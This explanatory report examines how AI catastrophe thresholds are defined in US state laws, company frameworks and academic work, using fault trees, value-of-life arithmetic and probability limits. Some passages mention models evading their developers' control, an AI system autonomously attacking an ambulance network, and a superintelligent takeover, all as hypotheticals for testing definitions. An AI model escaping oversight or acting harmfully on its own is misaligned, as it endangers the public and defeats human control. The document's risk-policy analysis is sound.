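# Thresholds for AI catastrophe: how they are defined, how they could be tracked, and what AI in war tells us

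## What is a threshold for catastrophe, and what could a "minimum viable" one mean?

A threshold for AI catastrophe is a limit, set in advance, on how much harm or risk people will accept from an AI system. Different bodies set it at very different levels. Suppose an AI model gives a group expert-level help in making a toxic chemical, and the group releases it in a crowded hall, killing 60 people. This would be a catastrophe under a Californian law, but not by the measure that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applies to its own models.

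*California SB 53* (2025) is a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, in one of a few listed ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. The company chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that a revision was under way, so the threshold may change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law,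 uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths and warns that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

In risk management, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a model's knowledge of chemistry, which a drug researcher could use as readily as a poisoner. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates the hazard from the event (somebody releases a chemical agent) and from the consequence (injuries and deaths). Harm is the loss, and severity is its size in deaths, injuries or money. Probability is the chance of that harm over a stated period, such as a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A model can therefore be a grave hazard but a small risk, for instance if nobody hostile can get access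 to it.

### Severity, risk and capability thresholds

A severity threshold is the minimum harm an event must cause to count as a catastrophe. California's threshold of "more than 50" people is one example. People can use it to classify real or imagined events, but it gives little help to a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company must estimate how likely deaths are before any have occurred.

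A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of harm of a stated severity over a stated period. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest only a possible form for such a limit, in which criminals' use of a system must not raise the likelihood of X dollars of damage by more than Y percentage points. Companies did not appear to have chosen values for X and Y when the paper came out.

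Regulators who set risk thresholds for deaths usually set several pairs of probability and severity, because risks with the same average death toll can differ in severity. For example, a hypothetical yearly chance of 1 in 100 that 60 people die and one of 1 in 10,000 that 6,000 people die both average 0.6 deaths a year. Only the larger event would reach OpenAI's bar for severe harm, and a society may well want a stricter limit on it than the average suggests.

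But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so a third kind of threshold is used most in practice. A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system, which testers can examine directly, that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the company's model Astra was judged to have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The description of this level doesn't include a death toll or a probability. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

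It also leaves out much of what determines the risk. Koessler and colleagues point to the number of malicious people who might use a model, their skill and willingness, and how well society has prepared. A company that asks only whether an ability *could* lead to disaster, not how likely that is, may set its threshold too strictly. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that testing abilities in isolation can lead assessors to underestimate the danger as well as exaggerate it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk and not as risks themselves.

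A compute threshold, a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model, is even cruder. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Californian law applies only to models above 10^26. Developers can forecast this number before there is any model to test. But computation is a proxy for ability, which is already a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide whether a model may be released.

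| Threshold | What people set a limit on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The size of the harm | How likely the harm is |
| Risk | The probability of harm of a given size | Little in principle, but the estimates are unreliable |
| Capability | What a model can do | Who would misuse it, and what would stop them |
| Compute | The computation used in training | What the model can actually do |

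Thresholds further down the table are easier to measure but less closely connected to harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend working in the same direction, by first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts gave their views on 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that there should be different types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but this does not settle where any particular threshold should be set.

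### Catastrophic and existential harm

The word "catastrophic" also covers larger harms. Chin uses it for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, or for severe disruption of the global order. Chin calls a risk existential if it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Existential risks are thus a subset of catastrophic ones, and probably a small one, since an event that killed five million people would leave well over 99 per cent of humanity alive.

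After an attack that kills 60 people, or 6,000, investigators can work out what went wrong and legislators can change the threshold. They may not get that chance after an existential catastrophe. We therefore learn fairly little about extinction from evidence that a 50-death threshold is close, unless someone also explains how the smaller harm would grow into the larger one.

### Three readings of "minimum viable threshold"

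"Minimum viable threshold" is not an established term. It resembles "minimum viable product", the software industry's name for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to give to users, but it is unclear from the analogy whether the harm, the set of causes or the test should be minimal.

One reading of a "minimum viable" threshold is a severity floor, the smallest harm that counts as a catastrophe. California's figure is a floor of this kind, and it rests on a decision. An earlier version of the same bill, which a committee of the California Assembly analysed, set the figure at more than 100 people. People can give reasons for 50 or for 100, but no measurement could show which is correct.

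The phrase could instead mean a sufficient set, which is the smallest combination of capabilities, access and conditions that would make a catastrophe possible. In the attack on the crowded hall, the set might consist of a model with expert-level knowledge, a hostile group able to use it, and a failure of whatever would normally stop the release. Deciding what belongs in the set is a factual question, though it may be hard to answer.

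The remaining possibility is a minimum trigger, the simplest common, testable signal that is good enough to act on. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes triggers of this kind, shared capability thresholds based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. A trigger can be far removed from actual harm and still be useful, as a smoke alarm is, but it needs some connection to a danger. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in 2024, says a good "tripwire" should be tied to a plausible account of how the harm would happen, and that the potential damage should be very high and the necessary protections potentially hard to put in place. He looked for threats with a real chance of costing society more than $100 billion. A number that every laboratory could measure would not be a viable threshold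 if it had no link to such a threat.

The readings can lead to very different conclusions about the attack that killed 60 people. It exceeds the severity floor of 50 deaths, and the sufficient set was complete, since the attack succeeded. Yet a trigger might never have gone off. If the developer had trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the model would not be a "frontier model" under California law, and the incident would fall outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk however many people had died. The reverse happened with Astra, where a capability threshold triggered stronger safeguards because of what the model could do, without requiring a count of victims.

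### Fault trees and the sufficient set

Safety engineers use fault trees to find which combinations of failures are enough to cause an accident. A fault tree starts with one accident, the "top event", such as damage to a reactor's core, and breaks it down into the failures that produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures any one of which is enough. A minimal cut set is a group of failures that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. One tree can have several minimal cut sets. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

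A small tree for an AI-assisted attack needs only four events:

- A: a model can give expert-level help with a weapon.
- B: the developer's safeguards fail to block a hostile user.
- C: a thief copies the model and runs it without safeguards.
- D: the attackers build and use the weapon, and nobody stops them in time.

The attack happens if A and D both occur and at least one of B and C occurs as well:

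Attack = A AND D AND (B OR C)

This tree has two minimal cut sets, {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}. All four events together would also produce the attack, but that set is not minimal because either B or C could be removed and the attack would still happen.

A appears in both cut sets. As long as no model has the ability, neither a failed safeguard nor a theft leads to this attack, which is a good reason to watch capabilities. But A is not a cut set by itself, so even after a model crosses a capability threshold, the other events in one of the cut sets still have to occur for the attack to happen.

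Suppose, for illustration, that A already holds and that over a year B has a probability of 10 per cent, C of 2 per cent and D of 5 per cent, all independent. The probability that B or C occurs is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98) = 0.118. Multiplying this by 0.05 for D gives 0.0059, or about 0.6 per cent a year. Perfect safeguards against hostile users would cut the total only to 0.1 per cent, because the route through theft would remain open. Halving the probability of D, which lies on both routes, would halve the total.

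Independence is a strong assumption. Most current AI risk models make it and few justify it, according to Jackson and colleagues. A group clever enough to defeat the safeguards is probably better than average at the rest of the plan too. If D had a probability of 50 per cent whenever B occurred, the yearly figure would rise from 0.6 per cent to about 5 per cent, even with the same tree and cut sets. Modellers should check each pair of events for dependence, which means checking six pairs for four events and 45 for ten.

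This method suits reactors because engineers know the components and can specify in advance most of the ways they fail. Jackson and colleagues give several reasons why it suits AI systems less well. Language models work in open-ended settings, their errors can be hard to spot in their output, and the logic of their decisions is opaque. Their general abilities make possible kinds of failure that nobody had listed, and improvements in the models can suddenly shift the probabilities. Much also depends on people, since attackers change their methods when defenders do, and a tree that runs in one direction from causes to accident cannot easily represent that feedback.

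The tree above has such a gap, because it contains no branch for a model that acts harmfully without a hostile user. If that route exists, the 0.6 per cent is too low, and the arithmetic would not reveal the omission. Chin raises a further difficulty, drawing on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents": in complex and tightly coupled systems, each part can appear to work as intended while minor failures interact in ways that nobody foresaw. An analyst who builds a tree from known component failures will tend to miss these accidents.

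Researchers have started to adapt the method. Jackson and colleagues describe an approach by Wisakanto and colleagues that begins with a catalogue of a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact, rather than with a few familiar attack scenarios, as other analysts do. It produces risk bands with the assumptions written out, instead of single probabilities. Even a tree without numbers can reveal a bottleneck or a gap in the evidence. For an open-ended system, though, the tree's list of cut sets is incomplete. It can show that a certain combination would be enough for a catastrophe, but not that every other combination is safe.

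## How much harm, and caused in what way, makes an AI catastrophe?

Drawing a fault tree for an AI catastrophe requires first defining the catastrophe, and definitions differ widely in how much harm they require. The lowest threshold is 51 victims, all of whom might survive. The highest is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people. Most definitions also specify how the AI system must have contributed to the harm, and some exclude harm caused by certain users.

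### From 51 victims to a tenth of humanity

California's law also counts more than $1 billion of property damage as enough, even if the harm doesn't reach the floor of more than 50 people, according to the text of SB 53 on the legal reference site Counsel Stack. California's governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar one on 19 December, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026).

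New York's AI safety law now has a threshold of more than 50 people, as later descriptions of it say. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, a press report on the bill, gives the earlier figure of 100. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people". Hochul signed it after negotiating a replacement for much of its content. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its whole text was replaced with California's. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the 2025 text and sets the floor at "more than fifty people". According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026 and enforcement starts on 1 January 2027.

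New York apparently halved its threshold from 100 to 50 to match California, not because anyone had found a better reason for the lower number. The law became weaker in other ways, even though a lower threshold sounds stricter. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the new text has no equivalent of the old ban on deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

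Illinois has since adopted the same floors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the state's definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported the financial floor as $1 million, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets it at $1 billion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill, has a floor of 100 or more people, and another Illinois bill has a floor of more than 100. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, uses California's floors of 50 people and $1 billion.

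The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has drafted a model bill for state legislators to copy. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had not been careless. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A disruption counts regardless of the number of victims.

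AI companies have set their own floors much higher. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, defined a catastrophe as "large-scale devastation", such as thousands of deaths or losses of several hundred billion dollars (quoted in Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*). Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, so the 2023 definition may no longer apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a floor of similar size.

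Academic definitions require even more harm. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), wrote that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would make a global catastrophe and that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not. They deliberately left the threshold between those figures vague. In a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set the threshold at the death of about a tenth of the world's population, or something comparably bad.

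| Definition | People | Money | Implied dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text (repealed) | "death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" | At least $1 billion in damages to money or property rights | $10 million |
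| New York RAISE Act, 2026 text | "death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people" | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
| Future of Life Institute model bill (2026) | 100 or more deaths, or 500 or more substantial injuries or illnesses | More than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months | $10 million per death, $2 million per injury |
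| Anthropic's first policy (2023, since replaced) | "thousands of deaths" | "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" | Roughly $100 million |
| OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Roughly $100 million |
| Karnofsky (2024) | No figure | More than $100 billion in cost to society | None |
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | $1 million |
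| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) | About a tenth of humanity | No figure | None |

These definitions serve different purposes. The state laws mainly determine what a company must assess, publish and report. The companies wanted to know which dangers justify their most expensive safeguards, and the academics were studying threats to civilisation. A person could sensibly use 50 deaths for the first purpose and 10 million for the last. It is misleading, though, to quote a probability estimated for one threshold as if it applied to another.

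### The price of a life

Setting one threshold in lives and another in money implies an exchange rate between them. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion imply a rate of $20 million a person. The legislators may never have calculated this rate, but their law requires developers to treat a risk of killing 51 people and a risk of destroying slightly more than $1 billion of property as the same kind of risk.

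American government agencies already use an exchange rate like this, which they call the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, or how much extra pay they demand to accept a slightly higher risk. It therefore isn't the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which was the US Department of Transportation's value for 2024.

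By that measure, 50 deaths are equivalent to $685 million, and $1 billion is equivalent to 73 deaths. California's two thresholds are therefore fairly close for round numbers, with the one for property nearly 50% higher than the one for deaths.

This agreement does not hold for injuries. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, whereas the Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5 per cent of a death, or about $1.4 million. Such injuries to 51 people, valued at about $73 million in total, would therefore meet the law's threshold, while $900 million in property damage would not. Tsalidis's model bill is closer to the department's valuation because it counts five injuries as one death.

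The companies' floors imply a much higher dollar value per death. Dividing the lowest values, $100 billion and 1,000 deaths, gives $100 million a person, about seven times the official value. But "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are so loose that the true figure could be several times higher or lower. A company using such a floor would react sooner to a threat to lives than to a purely financial threat that an economist would consider equally bad. Karnofsky gives no number of victims, but his $100 billion corresponds to about 7,300 deaths at the official value, so his floor is similar to the companies'.

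Bostrom and Ćirković's figures imply a value of only $1 million per life. A worldwide average should perhaps be lower than an American one, since people in poorer countries have less money to spend on reducing risks. But then a definition of catastrophe would give more weight to rich victims than to poor ones. Kasirzadeh asks what ethical and economic principles should guide how human life is valued in different regions, and none of the definitions in the table specifies any.

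No definition adds deaths and financial losses together. An attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both of California's thresholds, even though the total loss would be about $1.5 billion at the official value of a life.

### Losses, incidents and inflation

Whether a loss counts depends on its kind as well as its amount. Under SB 53 and the New York law, property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes this exclusion for California. Suppose a cyberattack closes a large port for two weeks and costs businesses $3 billion in delayed trade and lost wages, but damages almost nothing. The full $3 billion would count as "economic damage" under OpenAI's definition and as a cost to society under Karnofsky's. Under the state laws,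 a court would have to decide how much of the lost income was a loss of property.

The three state laws also require the harm to come from a "single incident", but none defines the term. If a model released a self-copying program that spread through 40 hospitals over six weeks and 70 patients died, this could be one incident with 70 deaths or 40 incidents with one or two deaths each. A similar question arose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers spent years in court over whether the two plane strikes were one "occurrence" or two, because the insurance covered about $3.5 billion for each.

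Tsalidis avoids some of this by adding up the harm from all of one developer's models over any twelve months. If a company's models caused ten deaths a month in unconnected incidents, the total would reach 100 in the tenth month and meet the model bill's floor, whereas under SB 53 no single incident would be large enough. But a yearly total grows with the number of users, so a product with a billion users might reach 100 deaths more because it is popular than because it is dangerous. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and hardly anyone would call the hundredth death of the year in a large carmaker's vehicles a catastrophe.

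Inflation lowers the property-damage thresholds in real terms unless legislators raise them. At 3 per cent a year, $1 billion loses half its value in about 23 years, while the threshold of 50 people stays the same. By then, in today's prices, California's ratio of property damage to people harmed would have fallen from $20 million a person to $10 million, and property losses of about $500 million would count as catastrophes. The federal FRONTIER bill would let an official take inflation into account when raising the revenue and spending figures that determine which companies it covers, but this power doesn't extend to the $1 billion in its definition of catastrophic risk.

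The laws set a much lower threshold for reporting. Developers in all three states must report a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. Under the FRONTIER bill, a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. A legislature can therefore collect information about small harms while reserving the word "catastrophic" for large ones.

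### What the AI system must have done

Suppose the group that killed 60 people in a crowded hall included a chemist, and the AI model's help raised the group's chance of making the chemical from 30 to 60 per cent. Did the model cause the catastrophe?

Anthropic's 2023 definition required that an AI model "directly caused" the devastation and that the devastation "wouldn't have occurred without it". Read literally, "directly" excludes the attack, because people made the chemical and released it. But the same policy listed the misuse of AI for chemical and other weapons as one of the two main sources of catastrophic risk, so it is very unlikely that the company meant to exclude all misuse.

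The other condition, which lawyers call a "but-for" test, is that the harm would not have happened without the model. We can't know whether that is true in this case. If the model never caused a group to fail, then for every 60 such groups that succeed with it, 30 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that this group needed it is (60 − 30) / 60, or 50 per cent. A court that required the claim to be more likely than not would narrowly reject it. In general, a single attack is more likely than not to have depended on a model only if the model more than doubled the chance of success. If a model raised the chance from 30 to 50 per cent, the claim would fail for every attack, even though the model would cause about 20 extra attacks across 100 such groups.

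California, New York and Illinois use a looser test. Their laws cover a foreseeable risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the harm. Expert advice that doubled the attackers' chances would probably count, but the laws don't define a material contribution, so it is hard to guess whether a court would count raising those chances from 55 to 60 per cent. One of the unsuccessful Illinois definitions covers a risk that a model "will result in" the deaths, which appears to be a stricter test.

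The New York State Senate's 2025 text was the most elaborate. It covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", but set three further conditions for harm inflicted by another person. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means, such as a different design or better security. In the case of the hall, a developer might have escaped liability if a very skilled thief had stolen its well-guarded model, but a developer with no safeguards would not. This test mixes cause with blame, which suits a law that punishes companies but would be a strange way to count catastrophes, since the number of deaths is the same in both cases.

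The state laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model that chatbots run on. If the chemist could have found the recipe in a library, the developer isn't responsible when its model repeats it. But a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. Otherwise, each company could point to the others' models, and more information would become exempt with every release.

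Finally, the harm must arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software and directs each step of a $3 billion attack, the attack seems to fall outside the definition because a human oversees it. The FRONTIER bill would close this gap by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model must not help with. Help with an ordinary bomb would remain outside the definition, as would most accidents, such as a model making a mistake while running a chemical plant.

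### Kasirzadeh's objections and cumulative harm

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, treats company safety policies as attempts to measure something nobody can observe directly. Her paper examines Anthropic's 2023 policy in most detail, and three of her objections concern the definition of a catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh objects that nobody has justified the numbers, or explained why a catastrophe should begin at 10,000 deaths and not 100,000, or at hundreds of billions of dollars and not hundreds of millions. Whoever chooses the number has some power to decide what a life is worth, and may have a reason to choose badly. A company could argue for a higher death threshold so that its model would fall into a lower risk class and face weaker rules. Kasirzadeh wants international groups of AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers to work out and publish the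 reasons for each threshold, and to decide how often to review it.

Another problem is that the 2023 definition applies to one model at a time. Several models could each stay below the threshold but exceed it together. Kasirzadeh cites work by Jones and colleagues on attackers who combine models that testers have found to be safe individually. An attacker might give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a powerful model with strong safeguards, and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model that has none.

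She also argues that focusing only on direct causes misses much of the danger. An AI arms race could make a war more likely even if no model directly caused it, and AI-written misinformation could slowly destroy trust in democratic institutions. She suggests that researchers might simulate such causal chains, but admits that predicting them over long periods would be enormously complex.

The newer laws' phrase "materially contribute" allows for indirect causes much better than "directly caused" did. But the state laws still refer to an incident involving "a frontier model", and Tsalidis adds up harm only across a single developer's models. If an attacker used one company's model for chemistry and another's for planning, each model's contribution might therefore be too small to be clearly material. The but-for test can fail altogether here. If either model alone would have been enough, removing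 one would not have prevented the attack, so by this test neither caused it. The same problem arises in cases where two fires merge and burn down a house, and some courts responded by asking whether each fire was a "substantial factor" in the loss.

Harms can also interact. Suppose that during a heatwave AI-written rumours persuade people to ignore official warnings, and in the same week an AI system acting on its own attacks the network that dispatches ambulances. Alone, the rumours would have killed 10 people and the attack 15. Together they kill 90, because many of those who ignored the warnings then can't get an ambulance. Stopping the rumours would have saved 75 lives, and stopping the attack would have saved 80. Adding those figures gives 155 deaths, because it counts 65 of the 90 twice. Someone who instead adds up what each event would have done alone will count only 25 deaths and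 conclude that there was no catastrophe.

In other work from 2024, Kasirzadeh extends this idea to existential risk. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a moderate shock causes them to collapse. How likely this is depends on how quickly societies recover. Suppose a country's capacity to cope starts at 100 points, AI-related disruptions remove 10 points a month, and repairs restore 8. The capacity runs out after 50 months. If repairs restored 10 points a month, it would never run out. Checking each month's harm against a threshold of 50 points would not distinguish the two cases before the collapse, because the disruptions remove 10 points a month in both.

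This makes accumulation a serious possibility, but it isn't evidence that AI harms are accumulating. Societies often learn from small disasters and become better prepared, so repairs might speed up as the harm grew. To show that this isn't happening, somebody would have to measure the recovery as well as the damage, and a definition of catastrophe based on single incidents gives nobody a reason to do so.

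Kasirzadeh's objections also conflict to some extent. She wants numbers that people can justify and measure reliably, but every indirect cause included in a definition makes the total harder to measure. If a war counts as an AI catastrophe because AI worsened an arms race, it may equally count as an oil catastrophe or an election catastrophe if those also contributed. Researchers could study these indirect causes without including them all in one threshold.

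### The case for a crude number

A crude number is useful because people can enforce it. The 2025 New York bill banned developers from deploying models with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the legislature had given no metrics or probability thresholds for what counted as unreasonable. Officials would have had to decide that themselves. A threshold of "more than 50 people" needs less interpretation, and a company can't easily renegotiate it after an accident.

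Many useful limits are arbitrary in this way. People don't suddenly become fit to vote on their eighteenth birthday, but a standard of "sufficient maturity" would be far worse than a fixed voting age. The objection that 50 has no deep justification is weaker if 40 or 70 would have worked about as well.

How precise the threshold must be depends on what happens when an event crosses it. Under the state laws, the definition mostly affects which risks a developer must assess and describe. A developer that prepares for an attack with 60 victims will have done most of the work for one with 45, so setting the threshold slightly too high or too low does little harm. Under Tsalidis's model bill, a hundredth death would make a developer liable for all the catastrophic harm regardless of fault, while after 99 deaths the victims would have to rely on other laws. One death could therefore change a developer's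 liability by billions of dollars, which makes Kasirzadeh's demand for reasons much harder to dismiss.

Agreement on one number is useful too. Kasirzadeh warned that different standards could lead to conflicts of interest, and three states now have the same number. That agreement came largely from copying California, so it doesn't show that the number is correct.

A coroner can usually establish whether 48 or 53 people died. It is harder to judge whether the risk was foreseeable, whether the model's contribution was material and whether the deaths belong to a single incident, and a fixed number doesn't remove those questions. The best defence of the 50-person floor is therefore only that it leaves one fewer thing to argue about.

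### Harm that the laws exclude

All three state laws exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", as does the FRONTIER bill. New York's 2025 text had no such exclusion in its definition of critical harm, but the state added one in 2026 when it adopted California's wording. Tsalidis's model bill doesn't contain the exclusion.

The exclusion applies only to lawful activity by the American federal government, which includes civilian agencies as well as the armed forces. An unlawful strike by American forces, or any strike by a foreign army, isn't excluded, but it would still have to cause harm in one of the three listed ways to meet the definition. If a model proposes a target and an officer approves it after a real review, there is meaningful human oversight. If a weapon attacks without such oversight, a lawful killing in war still isn't normally murder. Many military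 uses would therefore fall outside the definition even without the exclusion. The main exceptions are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and cases in which a model escapes control.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government or a private company. The exclusion applies whether or not the use is lawful. The Act still covers a system that its maker sells for both military and civilian purposes, but if an army adapts a commercial product for purely military use, that use can fall outside the Act.

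These exceptions exist for ordinary legal reasons. An American state has little power to regulate the federal government, and the EU's member states have kept responsibility for their own national security. Neither implies that wartime deaths are less serious, or that AI can't cause a catastrophe in war.

A count that relies on the legal definitions can leave out most of the deaths AI helps cause. Suppose that in one year terrorists kill 60 people with a chemical weapon that a frontier model helped them make, American forces lawfully kill 200 in a strike that an AI system planned, and a foreign army kills 150 in a strike that a model proposed and an officer approved. Only the 60 chemical weapon deaths would clearly come under SB 53. An analyst who used the law as a filter would record one catastrophe and miss 85 per cent of the 410 deaths. The count would stay the same even if such strikes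 became ten times as common.

Researchers would do better to apply the same minimum severity and causal test to every user, and to record separately who used the system and whether the use was lawful. They could then exclude the military cases when studying what California regulates, and include them when estimating how much harm AI does.

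## How likely may a catastrophe be before the risk is too high?

A severity threshold, such as California's floor of more than 50 victims, needs a probability and a time period before anyone can base a decision on it. A developer would probably release a model with a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing such an event next year, but shouldn't release one with a 1-in-10 chance.

The period matters because small yearly risks accumulate. A risk of 1 per cent a year becomes 26 per cent over 30 years. Whoever sets the limit must also specify what it covers, such as a single model or all models together. If 20 models are each allowed a separate risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the total can reach about 2 per cent a year.

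### Limits in other fields

Aviation regulators limit the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, an airline that flies a million hours a year would have one such failure every thousand years on average, and a world fleet that flies 100 million hours a year would have one every ten years. The same limit therefore allows more accidents as flying grows. A limit for each AI model would likewise allow a higher total risk as the number of models grows.

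Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry uses two limits for a member of the public's yearly risk of death from one plant. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the usual British rule is that operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. This rule keeps companies from treating the upper limit as a target, though critics call it vague and say it can stifle innovation.

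Regulators must also decide which accidents share a limit. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the old total of 90. If an AI company set equal limits for biological, chemical and cyber risks, then added a fourth of the same size for loss of control, it would raise the total risk it accepted by a third unless it tightened the others.

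The Torino scale, which astronomers adopted in 1999, gives a possible asteroid impact a whole number from 0 to 10 based on its probability and the energy it would release. In January 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which means at least a 1 per cent chance of an impact that could destroy a local area. The estimated chance of an impact in December 2032 rose to about 3 per cent in February, but new observations brought it close to zero within days.

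The scale rates how much attention an asteroid deserves but doesn't set how much risk people should accept. Space agencies have separately agreed on thresholds for action. They would start planning a mission if an object more than 50 metres across had a chance above 1 per cent of hitting the Earth within 50 years. That rule specifies a severity (expressed as size), a probability, a period and a response. It works because astronomers can improve their estimate by watching the asteroid for a few more weeks, but nobody can track a terrorist group's future use of an AI model this way.

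### A frequency-number curve

Regulators often use a frequency-number curve to set limits on accidents that could kill many people. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the highest yearly frequency that regulators will tolerate for accidents that kill N people or more. A plant passes if its own curve stays below the regulator's at every point.

The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents, as Koessler and colleagues report it, allows at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the tolerated probability falls a hundredfold. For N deaths, the limit is 0.001 / N² a year, which is an inverse-square decrease, although they call it exponential. A regulator without a special aversion to large accidents might start from the same point but lower the limit only tenfold for each tenfold rise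 in deaths, which gives 0.0001 / N a year.

| Deaths (at least) | Dutch limit, per year | Proportional limit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 million |

Under the proportional limit, deaths multiplied by frequency always come to 0.0001 a year. Under the Dutch limit, the product falls from 0.0001 for an accident that kills ten people to 0.000001 for one that kills 1,000, so each death in the larger accident counts 100 times as much.

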